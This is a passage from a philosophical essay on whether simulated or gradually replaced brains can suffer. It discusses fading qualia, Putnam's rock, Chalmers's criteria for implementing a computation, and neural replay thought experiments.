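Mogensen argues that a biological view of consciousness can survive gradual replacement. Suppose that Smith's agony is a particular pattern of brain activity, just as water is H₂O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. Replacing neurons preserves the pattern but makes it less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity. Halfway through the replacement, it is indeterminate whether Smith has the original agony. He definitely doesn't have some weaker pain, because that would be a different pattern.

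Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point, it's indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of somebody else. Likewise, nobody in the series is definitely conscious and wrong about what they feel, so the sixth premise has no counterexample.

For philosophers who think that vague terms have sharp boundaries in unknown places, Mogensen offers another comparison. If you write a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no sentence left. An experience could likewise stay vivid until the brain activity that carries it no longer counts as brain activity.

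This reply faces a problem if the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first. We might then expect the person to hear and feel normally but see nothing, without noticing the loss. To avoid this result, Mogensen assumes holism, the view that parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of a whole. On this view, the remaining neurons can't produce hearing without sight, because they produce an experience only as part of a pattern that covers the whole brain.

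Holism is controversial, but Chalmers himself accepts it with some caveats. Mogensen also notes that people often reject holism because they accept the theory that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Such activity might not be available for introspection, so that theory casts doubt on the sixth premise as well. The philosopher Ned Block, who holds a biological view, rejects the premise. He thinks the half-replaced person's introspection is faulty, and that calling it healthy because it functions normally begs the question.

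These replies weaken the argument for substrate independence without giving a reason to believe the biological view. Mogensen's reply also raises a moral problem. If somebody mistreats the half-replaced Smith, there is no definite answer to whether they are torturing him or harming nobody, and knowing more about the chips wouldn't provide one. The pain in question is the original agony, not a milder pain.

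### Causal powers and living processes

Searle thought that brains produce minds through their causal powers. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, quote his claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that only machines can think, namely "brains and machines with internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". He allowed that materials other than neurons could have these powers, but he denied that running a program could be enough to produce a mind, whatever ran it. He compared this to simulating a fire, which doesn't burn down the neighbourhood.

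The fire example assumes that pain is like fire and unlike arithmetic, where a simulated calculation does give a real answer. Searle also doesn't specify which causal powers matter. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, complains that anyone who asks what these powers consist of is told just to accept that we have them. Unless we know what they are, we can't tell whether a chip has them, or why having them should make it wrong to hurt something.

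Biological naturalism, as Anil Seth and others defend it, is more specific. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) summarizes recent work by Seth and Block as proposing that consciousness may depend on the processes that keep an organism alive. This at least suggests why the material might matter morally. An organism has to keep itself alive, so things can go well or badly for it in a way they can't for a calculator. But plants keep themselves alive too, so a defender also has to explain what else pain requires.

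The proposal doesn't have to treat carbon as important. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, observes that a mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones a real heart does, and thinks neurons also do more than send electrical signals. If metabolism is part of the organization that matters, a chip that copies only a neuron's firing doesn't preserve that organization. Premise 3 could then be true even though the computer contains no victim, because switching to chips would have changed more than the material.

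In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth (2026), frame much of the current debate as a question about which level of a system determines experience. They distinguish five levels at which a system can be described, from its outward behaviour to its relations with its environment. They treat views about material as limits on what can realize the organization at a given level.

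If metabolism is relevant, the replacement experiment needs artificial cells that metabolize, and Chalmers can repeat his series with those. Eventually, the defender of biology has to say that two cells with all the same causes and effects still contribute differently to experience, or admit that only their organization matters.

### The abstraction fallacy

On the usual account of implementation, a decoding map f translates a machine's physical state p into an abstract state A. The machine implements a computation if the laws of physics take p to p′ whenever the program's rules take A to A′, where A′ = f(p′). Lerchner's main argument is about where f comes from, not about biology.

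A transistor can settle near 5 volts on its own. But counting every voltage near 5 as the same symbol, "1", is a decision, and he thinks only an experiencing agent, whom he calls the mapmaker, can make it. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit, though it may not affect the computation. With different maps, the same voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards, or stock prices. He concludes that computation presupposes experience and so can't produce it. The abstraction fallacy is mistaking the description for the physical process.

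Bishop and Nasuto trace this idea to Searle and to Alfred Korzybski's distinction between a map and its territory. They consider the objection that computation is a real property of mechanisms with the right causal structure, and answer that someone still has to choose the system's boundaries and decide which of its physical differences count as different states.

Even if computational descriptions need an interpreter, the thing described may still feel something. A neuroscientist can describe Smith's brain as a computer, using a map of her own, and Smith will still be in pain. The voltages in the computer running the simulation are as real as the activity in his brain, however anyone describes them. Lerchner accepts that an artificial system with the right "physical constitution" could be conscious, but we can't learn from the mapmaker argument which constitution is the right one.

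He argues that if running an algorithm on a chip produced experience, the experience would have to come from the chip's material and so wouldn't depend on the algorithm. But the currents in a chip simulating Smith differ from those in a chip calculating a payroll. Because the physical process changes with the program, a defender of organizational invariance can attribute the experience to that process.

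Lerchner also replies to the fading qualia argument. He thinks the loss of qualia is no mystery, because the replacement removes the metabolism they need. But the surgeon removes it one neuron at a time, so Lerchner still has to say what Smith feels halfway through. He could adopt Mogensen's answer. He also calls the silicon replacement "causally inert", which is hard to accept because the chip makes the neurons around it fire.

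If the argument works, it also applies to analog and quantum computers, and even to a clock, which is only moving metal until somebody reads the time from it. It would therefore exclude asr's simulation, the sum with the rocks and the djinn's energy states. But it wouldn't exclude an artificial copy of Smith that reproduced the physical processes themselves.

### Computations that die with their hardware

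Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that if computational functionalism is true, consciousness can't be the kind of computation that ordinary computers perform.

The term "mortal computation" comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. An ordinary program can run on another machine when the first one breaks. Hinton imagined hardware that learns by using its own quirks, such as irregular connections, so that what it learns is useless on any other device and is lost when the original breaks. Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it consists of standard operations, such as the instructions built into a processor, and as mortal otherwise.

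His proof starts from computational functionalism, which implies that there is some computation that everything in pain can perform. If this computation were a program, everything in pain could also perform the standard operations that make up the program. But some conscious animals presumably can't, because nobody can program a mouse the way people program laptops. So the computation isn't a program. Since a programmer can write any Turing computation as a program, it isn't a Turing computation either.

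By the same reasoning, addition wouldn't be a program, because a mechanical adding machine can add two numbers although nobody can program it. Kleiner could answer that the machine and a program that adds reach the same result by different computations, since he distinguishes a computation from the function it computes. But a functionalist can then say that pain is something different computations can have in common, such as a pattern of dependencies, which a mouse and a laptop could share without sharing any instructions.

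Kleiner leaves open the possibility that an ordinary computer could realize a mortal computation even though the computation isn't a program. If so, the simulation of Smith could still be conscious.

His argument therefore blocks digital rewritings at most. It doesn't make neurons special, and a series of chips with their own quirks might pass his test at every step until Smith was made entirely of silicon. It also doesn't explain why the victim should care whether a computation can be moved to another machine, since a pain that could survive the loss of its hardware seems just as unpleasant.

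### Irreversible records

Aaronson's 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* explored a physical condition for consciousness that doesn't require biology. He suggested that a conscious system must constantly and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records. This involves decoherence, in which information about a quantum system spreads into its surroundings until the system's alternative states no longer interfere with one another. Aaronson offered the condition as necessary but not sufficient, and didn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

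One puzzle behind the proposal is about running a simulation backwards. Quantum computers often reverse a calculation to clear away leftover data that would otherwise stop different branches of the calculation from interfering. The rule F(x, y) = (x + y, y) illustrates reversal with ordinary numbers. Applying it twice takes the victim from (3, 1) to (4, 1) and then to (5, 1). Subtracting y from x at each step takes her back to (4, 1) and then to (3, 1).

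If the forward run simulates someone's thoughts and feelings, does the backward run make them happen again, and if so, are the experiences the same or reversed? Or were there no experiences at all, because the two runs together leave the memory exactly as it was? For someone who thinks that only the overall result of a computation matters, simulated torture followed by its reversal is the same as leaving the computer alone.

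Under Aaronson's proposal, the simulation involves no experience, whether it runs forward or backward. To reverse the simulation perfectly, the quantum computer has to protect it from decoherence, so it never produces any lasting records.

An ordinary laptop does decohere, but Aaronson distinguishes systems that have a "clean digital abstraction layer". An observer can make a large-scale description of such a system without destroying it, and use that description to predict its behaviour very accurately, treating any quantum effects as random noise with known statistics. Computers and Geiger counters have this layer. It's an open question whether brains do. An exact copy of a brain might require details inside the neurons that nobody can measure without ruining the brain.

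If brains lack the layer, asr's simulation may be impossible, because no scan would capture enough of Smith. The surgeon also couldn't build digital chips that reproduce everything Smith's neurons do, so Chalmers's series of replacements couldn't start. If brains do have the layer, the scan and the chips might both work, but Smith's own brain would fail Aaronson's condition, so an ordinary brain would already refute the proposal. The proposal therefore escapes the gradual replacement argument only if brains lack the layer, which is a question for neuroscience.

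Aaronson also gives a moral reason for the condition. If you can perfectly undo whatever you do to a system, it's unclear what killing it would mean, and you could even "untorture" it. This argument makes more sense for death than for pain, since death is bad largely because it's permanent, whereas agony seems bad while it lasts. asr's first scenario ends with Smith fully restored, and most people still think the torture is wrong.

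Aaronson can reply that restoring Smith isn't the same as reversing what happened. The air in the room and the light leaving the Earth still carry traces of the torture. To erase all the records in his sense, you would have to run the physical history of the whole region backwards, and he accepts that even an atrocity would then never have happened. That is a lot to accept to keep the condition. The condition also implies that whether somebody is conscious now can depend on whether records survive billions of years from now, as he reluctantly acknowledges.

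One commenter asked whether a reversible computer would suddenly become conscious if a single photon escaped. Aaronson replied that one photon carries away too little information to matter, and that decoherence isn't sufficient for consciousness. This leaves open how much information has to escape, and whether pain would increase gradually with that amount.

He says he has no convincing argument for the proposal from first principles, but he recommends it for further attention because it would resolve many puzzles at once.

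### Starting the sequence in living tissue

Under any of these positions, someone could build a similar sequence without a computer. The young man's brain in Zuboff's story is alive. Suppose the machine connected to it triggers each neuron from a stored list of the firings that occurred while he was in agony. The cells have the right chemistry, and they metabolize. If living neurons ordinarily amplify microscopic events into lasting records, these might still do so. But no firing causes the next. The machine could then scramble the list, so that the same cells fire in a pattern that looks random.

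The material here is the same throughout, so someone who thinks only living tissue can feel pain still has to decide whether the man suffers when the machine plays back the list, and whether he suffers when it plays back the scrambled list.

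## When a physical process counts as performing a computation

While the machine fires the young man's neurons from a list, his brain goes through the states of a brain in agony. Whether his brain also performs the computation of a brain in agony is less clear, and the same doubt arises about asr's replay. A computational functionalist therefore has to say when two physical processes perform the same computation. Applying Premise 4 also requires such a criterion, to distinguish a new way of carrying out the old computation from a new computation.

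"The same computation" can mean the same function or the same method. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) describes two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else. The other first checks exhaustively whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Both compute the same function, but only the second seems to test for primes. If pain is a computation, the method presumably matters, because an actor can scream as convincingly as someone in pain.

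### Putnam's rock

The usual account of implementation, which Lerchner relied on, is called the simple mapping account. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, divides it into two conditions. A decoding map must exist, and under that map the system's transitions must mirror those of the abstract machine. The account applies to both transistors and brass cogs. It also doesn't require an observer, since, as Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, whether a suitable map exists doesn't depend on anybody having thought of it.

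In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that these conditions are far too easy to meet. His argument concerns finite automata, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each one. If an automaton takes no input, a given state always has the same successor. Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system runs every automaton that takes no input, as long as the system isn't shielded from its surroundings.

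A rock's total state is its physical condition in full detail. Putnam reasoned that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because gravity and radiation from natural clocks constantly affect it. Let r1 be the set of total states the rock goes through in the first minute of a four-minute period, r2 the set for the second minute, and so on. Since no total state recurs, the four sets don't overlap, so a map can give each one any label.

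| Minute | Physical state | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | r2 | B | 2 |
| 3 | r3 | A | 3 |
| 4 | r4 | B | 3 |

On the first map, "A" means r1 or r3 and "B" means r2 or r4, so the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, like an automaton in which A leads to B and B leads to A. On the second map, the rock has counted to three and stopped.

asr's simulation has 10,000 timesteps. If we divide ten seconds of the rock's history into 10,000 sets and let each one stand for the matching state of Smith's brain, the rock has simulated his torture. Another map would make it simulate ten seconds of bliss. Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind his computer, which contains so much microscopic movement that some pattern in it supposedly has the structure of the WordStar word processor. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, traces the idea back to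 Ian Hinckfuss, who in the 1970s made the point about a bucket of water standing in the sun.

Together, computational functionalism and the simple mapping account imply that every rock is in both agony and bliss. Premise 5 would then be false, but running the simulation would also do Smith no special harm, since the rocks were already simulating him. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the basis of a theory of mind, while its defenders usually conclude that the simple mapping account leaves something out.

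An obvious objection is that the state "r1 or r3" looks artificial. Chalmers didn't pursue this objection because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Sprevak points out that legitimate states have the same form. A rock can have a given electric charge in many unconnected regions of its space of possible states, and a computer can represent the same thing with signals in different components.

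### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objected to Putnam's treatment of transitions between states. Putnam had matched the rock to a single run of the automaton, but the rule "A leads to B" covers every occasion, including those that never arise. A system implements the automaton only if it would go into B whenever it was in A, however it got there. The rock fails this test in two ways.

One problem is that the rock's actual transitions are accidents. If an extra photon had hit the rock in the second minute, the rock might have entered a total state outside all four sets, which the map assigns no computational state to. Putnam had argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he had to include whatever reaches the rock from outside during that next minute. Chalmers thought this was cheating, because once we fix everything that will happen to the rock,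 it's no surprise that its next state is fixed too.

The map also covers only the states that came up in the four minutes. Suppose the automaton has a third state, C, which leads to A. C didn't come up, so the map assigns it no physical state of the rock, and we can't say what the rock would do in C.

Not everybody accepts that such counterfactual possibilities are relevant. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) relies on the weaker claim that every open system goes through the states of a given run. Klein notes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Tim Maudlin, who attacks computationalism on separate grounds, grants that counterfactual conditions are enough to deal with the rock.

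Chalmers went on to show that they aren't quite enough. Suppose we attach a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever somebody sets it. We write [2, 1] when the clock is at 2 and the dial is at 1, and the map depends only on these two readings.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
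| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

Stray photons no longer matter, because the clock is reliable. If the system were in C, it would now go into A, since only [1, 2] stands for C and the clock would move the system on to [2, 2]. An automaton with more unvisited states needs more dial settings. The clock must never run out, or its last state would have no successor, but Chalmers didn't think this was especially unrealistic. He added that most physical systems probably contain something that can serve as a clock, and that marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

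So Putnam's result holds with a small amendment. Chalmers accepted it but attributed it to the automata having no input. Without input, an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states until it ends in a loop, so it can't adequately describe a mind. He remarked that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did but wouldn't be a cognitive system, because nothing could make it follow a different sequence.

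Adding inputs helps only a little. A system running an automaton with inputs must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives, which a clock can't do. But if the system also contains a recorder that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs, the map can label each of those states with the state the automaton would have reached. The system then counts as running every automaton that would give the same outputs as it does for every series of inputs. The machine that only outputs 0 counts as a prime tester once it has a recorder and a dial. By the same reasoning, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances count as running the same automaton if each carries a video camera and a dial, whatever happens inside their heads.

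### Separate parts for separate components

Chalmers thought the underlying problem was that the states of these automata have no internal structure. He proposed describing minds with combinatorial state automata instead. Like a functional organization, such an automaton consists of components whose next states can depend on one another. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate part of the system and the parts would interact as the automaton's rules require for every combination of states.

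The rule F from the rock sum, which turns (x, y) into (x + y, y), is a simple example. Suppose the left half of Putnam's rock goes through the states u1, u2 and u3 while the right half goes through v1, v2 and v3. Let the left-hand states stand for 3, 4 and 5, and let the right-hand states all stand for 1. The rock has then gone through (3, 1), (4, 1) and (5, 1), as the victim did. But under F, y affects x. If the left half had been in u1 and the right half in a state that stands for 2, the left half would have had to go straight into a state that stands for 5, and nothing in the rock ensures that it would. Putting a clock in each half wouldn't help, because neither clock would affect the other.

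This requirement leaves much less freedom to adjust the map. If there are three components that can each take ten values, the map has to match only 30 values with physical states, but all 1,000 combinations of those values must lead to the right result. Each extra component adds ten values and multiplies the number of combinations by ten.

Cheating is still possible if every part records the states of all the parts at every step. Each new physical state then has a unique history, so the map can give it whatever label the automaton requires. But with three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) times as long. A brain has many more than three components, and Chalmers estimated that a system built this way would fill the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He wanted to exclude even these impossible systems,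 perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details open.

The extra structure disappears if the components of a state need not be separate parts. Sprevak shows this by encoding each pair (x, y) as the single number 2^x × 3^y, so (3, 1), (4, 1) and (5, 1) become 24, 48 and 96. Because 2 and 3 are prime, each number determines both components. An automaton with unstructured states can therefore go through the same sequence, and the clock and dial can imitate it.

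But Sprevak doubts that the parts have to occupy separate regions of space. A computer could store different parts in radio signals that have different frequencies but share the same space. A computer can also move data to a new location halfway through a calculation. Chalmers had already acknowledged the problem of moving data and suggested that a looser kind of independence might be enough.

Sprevak also argues that separate regions aren't sufficient. He divides a system into neighbouring regions, applies Putnam's argument to each, and treats whatever happens at the borders as inputs and outputs. He says it isn't hard to extend this to circumstances that didn't arise, but he doesn't show how. Any extension would have to avoid the problem of the growing records, so this objection is less convincing than the one about shared space.

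### Maps that do the computing

We can also exclude the rock by limiting the map. Labeling its 10,000 sets requires a list of Smith's brain states, which takes up 1.2 exabytes by asr's figures. As with the pebble and Alice, whoever writes that list must already have simulated Smith, so the rock is useless.

Aaronson has made this argument with a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. To use it, we would have to encode a position in its initial state and decode a good move from its final state. He conjectures that for any program that plays chess with the waterfall's help, another program could play equally well without it, using about the same time and memory. If so, the computation of the move happens entirely in the encoding and decoding.

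The choice of encoding can make any problem look easy. Finding the prime factors of 1591 takes some effort, but if we write every number as a product of primes, the input is already "37 × 43" and a photocopier can produce the answer by copying it.

Complexity theorists met a similar difficulty when they looked for the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They wanted to call a problem hardest if a device that solves it would let us solve all the others. But if the program that translates between problems can run for polynomial time, it can solve the other problem without the device, so every problem would count as hardest. Theorists therefore restrict the translating program, usually to a working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which for a million-bit input is a small multiple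 of 20 bits. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translating program is too weak to perform the computation itself.

A map has to be both short and fast, because a limit on length alone would not be enough. A map could contain only Smith's first brain state and the rules for simulating him, and use the rock as a clock. If the rock is in the 400th set, the map simulates 400 timesteps and gives the result. This map needs only about a ten-thousandth of the storage that the full list does, but it takes a lot of computing. The full list is very long but quick to consult, so a limit on computing time alone would not exclude it.

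A short map can't make a rock stand for just anything. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 maps of up to a million bits, and each gives the rock's ten seconds one history, so with these maps the rock can stand for fewer than 2^1,000,001 histories. By asr's figures, a single state of Smith's brain contains about 10^15 bits, so there are around 2^(10^15) possible starting states. Nearly all of the lives that Putnam could find in a rock therefore need maps much longer than a million bits.

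*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a post on LessWrong, also rejects these examples on grounds of computational complexity. A commenter objected that the map is inert, and that even if it contains all the complexity, the activity it interprets still takes place in the rock. This is true, but if maps of any complexity are allowed, we can interpret the same activity equally well as agony or as bliss, and the objection gives us no reason to favor either interpretation.

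### Whether the limits depend on an observer

The length of a map depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language with a one-letter word for the entire list of Smith's brain states, and the rock's map would be short in that language. But a program that translates this language into an ordinary one would have to contain the list. The shortest descriptions of the same thing in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator between them. For ordinary languages, that difference is tiny compared with 1.2 exabytes, so the rock needs a very long map in all of them. The choice of language might matter for small systems, because the translator could be longer than the map.

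Where to put the limit is less clear. Complexity theory mostly describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and Smith's ten seconds are a single problem of a fixed size. Perfect chess on an ordinary board would take about 10^60 steps, which is infeasible in practice, but the theory doesn't strictly apply because that number is fixed. Giving less weight to minds that need longer maps would avoid a cutoff, but it would change the claim from whether a mind exists to how much it counts.

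*Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, another LessWrong post, treats this sort of vagueness as a decisive objection to functionalism. It argues that computation is part of how we describe a system, whereas there is an objective fact about whether the system is conscious, so consciousness can't be computation. But the length of the shortest mapping from a machine to Smith's brain states is as objective as the machine itself, even if nobody can say exactly how long is too long. Still, a functionalist who wants a sharp boundary around consciousness needs more than a vague limit on that length.

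When asr's key is lost, the short map still exists in the mathematical sense, although nobody can find it. If we require only that a short and fast map exist, losing the key doesn't change whether the process counts as the computation. If somebody must be able to find the map, Smith's pain could depend on whether his torturer kept a note of the password.

Some philosophers accept that computation depends on how we look at a system. *Computation in Context* grants that everything may compute everything in some sense, but argues that the claim that a system performs a given computation is no longer trivial once the context supplies a particular way of regarding the system. In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo opposes a related view, held by Paul Schweizer and Joe Dewhurst, that a system's computational nature depends on an observer's explanatory perspective. Such views may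 suit engineers, who know what they want a machine for, but they are a poor fit for torture. If Smith's suffering consists in a computation, and the computation depends on the observer's perspective, the torturer could end the suffering by changing how he regards his computer.

On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of manipulating its states by a rule that doesn't depend on the material. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* discusses these functions as teleological, meaning that they concern what a thing is for. A heart is for pumping blood and a calculator is for doing sums, but an ordinary rock isn't for anything. This excludes Putnam's rock without any limit on the map. But if functions come from design or evolution, an exact copy of asr's computer that came together by chance wouldn't compute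 anything, and it would be odd if a machine's origin determined whether somebody inside it is in pain now. If functions come from the interests of users, the torturer again has too much control over whether the machine computes.

*Computational Implementation* (2016) treats the physical realization of a computation as a primitive concept, without defining it, on the grounds that most philosophically interesting concepts, such as cause and person, resist definition without circularity. That may be right, but people already disagree about the cases at issue here, and a primitive concept doesn't help to settle them. Sprevak wants an account that is clear, excludes the trivial cases and doesn't rely on anybody's mind. He thinks it is fairly easy to meet any two of these demands but hard to meet all three.

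### Verdicts on the rewritten simulation

The criteria give conflicting results for most of the rewritten versions of Smith's torture. In the table, "same" means that a version performs the same computation as the original simulation. The last column applies the limit on maps to a single run and requires nothing about what would happen in other circumstances.

| Process | Any map | Chalmers's conditions | A short, fast map |
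|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plus rocks, run beside the rocks | Same | Same | Same |
| The djinn's coordinates, one step at a time | Same | Different, if parts must be separate | Same |
| The djinn's formula, used afresh for every step | Same | Different | Same |
| Plain replay | Same | Different | Same |
| Replay under a one-time pad | Same | Different | Different |
| Putnam's rock | Same | None | None |

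The rock sum does well on every criterion. Suppose the machine keeps the sum and the rocks in memory together. The victim's x is the difference between the values in two memory cells, and her y is the difference between the values in two others, so x and y correspond to separate parts of the machine. Because F is linear, these differences follow F whatever numbers the cells contain, including numbers that never came up. Anyone who thinks the original simulation contains a victim because of its computation must say the same about the disguised one. If the machine runs the rocks first and discards their intermediate states, a map has to recalculate those states, but it still doesn't have to calculate what happens to the victim.

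The djinn's coordinates are harder to judge. A machine that stores x + y and x − y, tripling the first and leaving the second alone, gets every transition right for every starting state. But x is half the sum of the two stored numbers and y is half their difference, so each component depends on both memory cells. Under a strict reading of Chalmers's condition, this is a different computation. That seems too strict, and he suggests relaxing it so that a machine could directly implement one automaton, with separate parts, and count as implementing another if the two automata have a suitable mathematical relation. The relation would then need a limit, or the prime-number code would be suitable too. So even someone who accepts his account may need a limit on maps.

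The djinn's formula and the replay fail Chalmers's conditions because changing one state has no effect on the next, as the fault at step four showed for the formula. In both cases, the machine performs some computation, such as copying, but not the one that produces each of Smith's states from the one before.

A limit on maps doesn't detect this failure if we apply it to a single run, because the states in a replay are as easy to read as those in the simulation. Aaronson's version is more demanding because it requires a chess player to deal with every position, so a machine that has stored the moves of one game doesn't pass. Applied to Smith, this version requires the machine to give the right result for other starting states too, which the djinn's formula can do but a single recording can't.

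A machine can also perform more than one computation at once. Chalmers accepts this and says that a computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs might have two minds, each belonging to the machine together with one of its computations. Shagrir counts cases where one system implements several complex automata as evidence against the idea that computation is sufficient for a mind. For anyone who keeps that idea, the disguised simulation really does add up the numbers of a physically meaningless world, but it also performs the victim's computation.

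## Recordings, lookup tables and unfolded networks

A plain replay of Smith's torture has the same states as the simulation and is as easy to read, but none of its states produces the next. Comparing systems that lose different amounts of causal structure helps to decide whether that matters. A lookup table responds correctly to every input but skips the states in between. An unfolded network goes through every state, responds to every input, and lacks only the loops.

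### Playing back the torture

At asr's rate of 120 petabytes a second, the replay takes the memory through the same states as the simulation did, and at the same speed. Several commenters replied that Smith suffers only once, when somebody computes the recording. One of them also found it hard to believe that moving data from a disk could produce consciousness.

These replies give two reasons why the playback is harmless: the suffering has already happened, and the playback doesn't compute anything. Only the second applies to a recording that arose by chance. Suppose nobody has ever simulated Smith, but a disk full of random bits happens to contain all 10,000 timesteps. The recording takes up about 10^19 bits, so the odds against this are about 2^(10^19) to 1. It won't happen, but we can still ask whether playing the disk would be harmful. If it would be harmless, an earlier simulation can't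 be the reason, because there wasn't one. If it would be harmful, playing an ordinary recording seems harmful too, because the machine does exactly the same thing in both cases.

One commenter imagined finding an enormous table in space that lists the results of torturing a simulated brain, and asked whether the table's existence alone would mean that Smith is tortured, if nobody had computed it. Another doubted that the question made sense, because moral judgments are about actions and events, and it was unclear what event had taken place. That objection is fair for a table that nobody uses, but loading the disk is an event, and someone can decide whether to do it.

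The history of a recording could still matter if repeating an experience adds nothing to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this view unification, as opposed to duplication, the view that a second run produces a second experience. Under unification, replaying an earlier simulation is harmless even if going through the states is enough for suffering. But rerunning the whole simulation would be harmless too, as would every repeat after the first in asr's simulation, which loops the same ten seconds. The chance recording would also hurt Smith the first time anybody played it. So someone who thinks that no playback hurts him needs the other reason, that a playback doesn't compute anything.

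### Imposing a recording on a living brain

The friends in Zuboff's story promise the young man any experience that neural activity can cause or constitute. If an experience is just a pattern of firing, it shouldn't matter what makes the neurons fire. The friends divide the brain until each neuron sits in its own bath, far from the others, with a device that makes it fire on schedule. The whole pattern still occurs, but it is hard to believe that anyone is having the experience.

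*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) updated the story with techniques from neuroscience. A voltage clamp is an amplifier that injects whatever current a neuron needs to stay at a chosen voltage. Researchers have used one to replay a recorded spike into a squid's giant synapse, and the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original spike. Nobody can do this to a whole brain. The largest electrode array the paper mentions had 65,536 channels, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

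In the thought experiment, a participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a device records every spike in her brain. The experimenters then do three things.

1. They clamp every neuron to its recorded voltages. The participant presses the button again, because the clamps also drive her motor neurons.
2. They shine light on specially modified receptors, which blocks every synapse. The neurons fire as before, because the clamps control them.
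3. They cut out the visual cortex, move it away and play the recording into both pieces. Further cuts leave single neurons scattered over any distance.

Suppose a spike in one neuron originally made another fire. During the replay, both fire at the right moments, but only because the clamps make them. The synapse between them still works in step 1 but doesn't affect the firing. Anyone who thinks the participant still sees green in step 1 therefore has trouble explaining why blocking the synapses would stop her. They could say that the chemistry of the synapses matters in itself. If they also accept step 2, they could say that the distance between neurons matters, but then they have to ask whether larger brains are less conscious. Someone who thinks the experience ends in step 1 avoids these problems, but has to accept that identical firing can occur with and without experience.

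Gidon and colleagues used these steps to compare theories of consciousness. Francis Crick and Christof Koch attributed experience to the firing of particular neurons, and nothing in their theory explains why scattering those neurons would end it. Under theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, consciousness could change in step 3, when the field changes. Under integrated information theory, a system is conscious only if its parts affect one another, so the participant loses consciousness in step 1.

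Global workspace theory holds that we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. Gidon and colleagues argue that a replay could reproduce the broadcast, and that the theory doesn't rule out even a scattered brain. A defender could object that broadcasting means influencing the receivers. The supposed senders don't influence the receivers during the replay, so on this reading the broadcast ends in step 1.

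Gidon and colleagues also point out that a heart would still pump blood if recorded activity were replayed into its muscle cells, which raises the question of why consciousness should be different. One answer is that a heart's job is to move blood, and anything that moves its cells correctly is enough to do that. The disagreement is about whether pain also depends only on the resulting activity.

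If a replay preserves experience, scientists who play recorded agony into an animal's brain are hurting the animal. If it doesn't, the replay acts like an anaesthetic, even while the animal shows every sign of pain. The answer could also limit what visual implants can do for blind people. Electrodes in the visual cortex can already produce sight, but if experience requires neurons to affect one another, controlling too many neurons could make sight worse.

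In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a version in which the clamp does not always inject current. Their model brain has five neurons and two input nodes. Green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates only one node, which makes only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green, then attached a clamp that injects current only when a neuron departs from the recording. Under red light, the clamp supplied the missing input, and all five neurons fired. Under green light, it injected no current, and the neurons made one another fire as usual.

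With the clamp on, the model would have responded as it does to green whatever the colour of the light. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it leaves the model unable to respond in any other way. They argue that this changes the computation, so a functionalist must accept that a device that does nothing to a brain can change what the brain feels. They say that integrated information theory has the same counterintuitive consequence, since it measures what a system could do as well as what it does.

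In asr's replay, the states don't produce one another and wouldn't respond to a change. Under green light, the clamped model's states do produce one another, but they still wouldn't respond to a change. Someone who thinks suffering requires only that each state actually produce the next can therefore say that the replay contains no suffering and that the idle clamp makes no difference.

### A machine that looks up its answers

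Unlike a recording, a lookup table responds to changes in its input. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used one to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He imagined programmers giving a machine a list of every possible conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side sounds sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It can keep up its side of any conversation for an hour just by searching the list. Block concluded that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one is intelligent.

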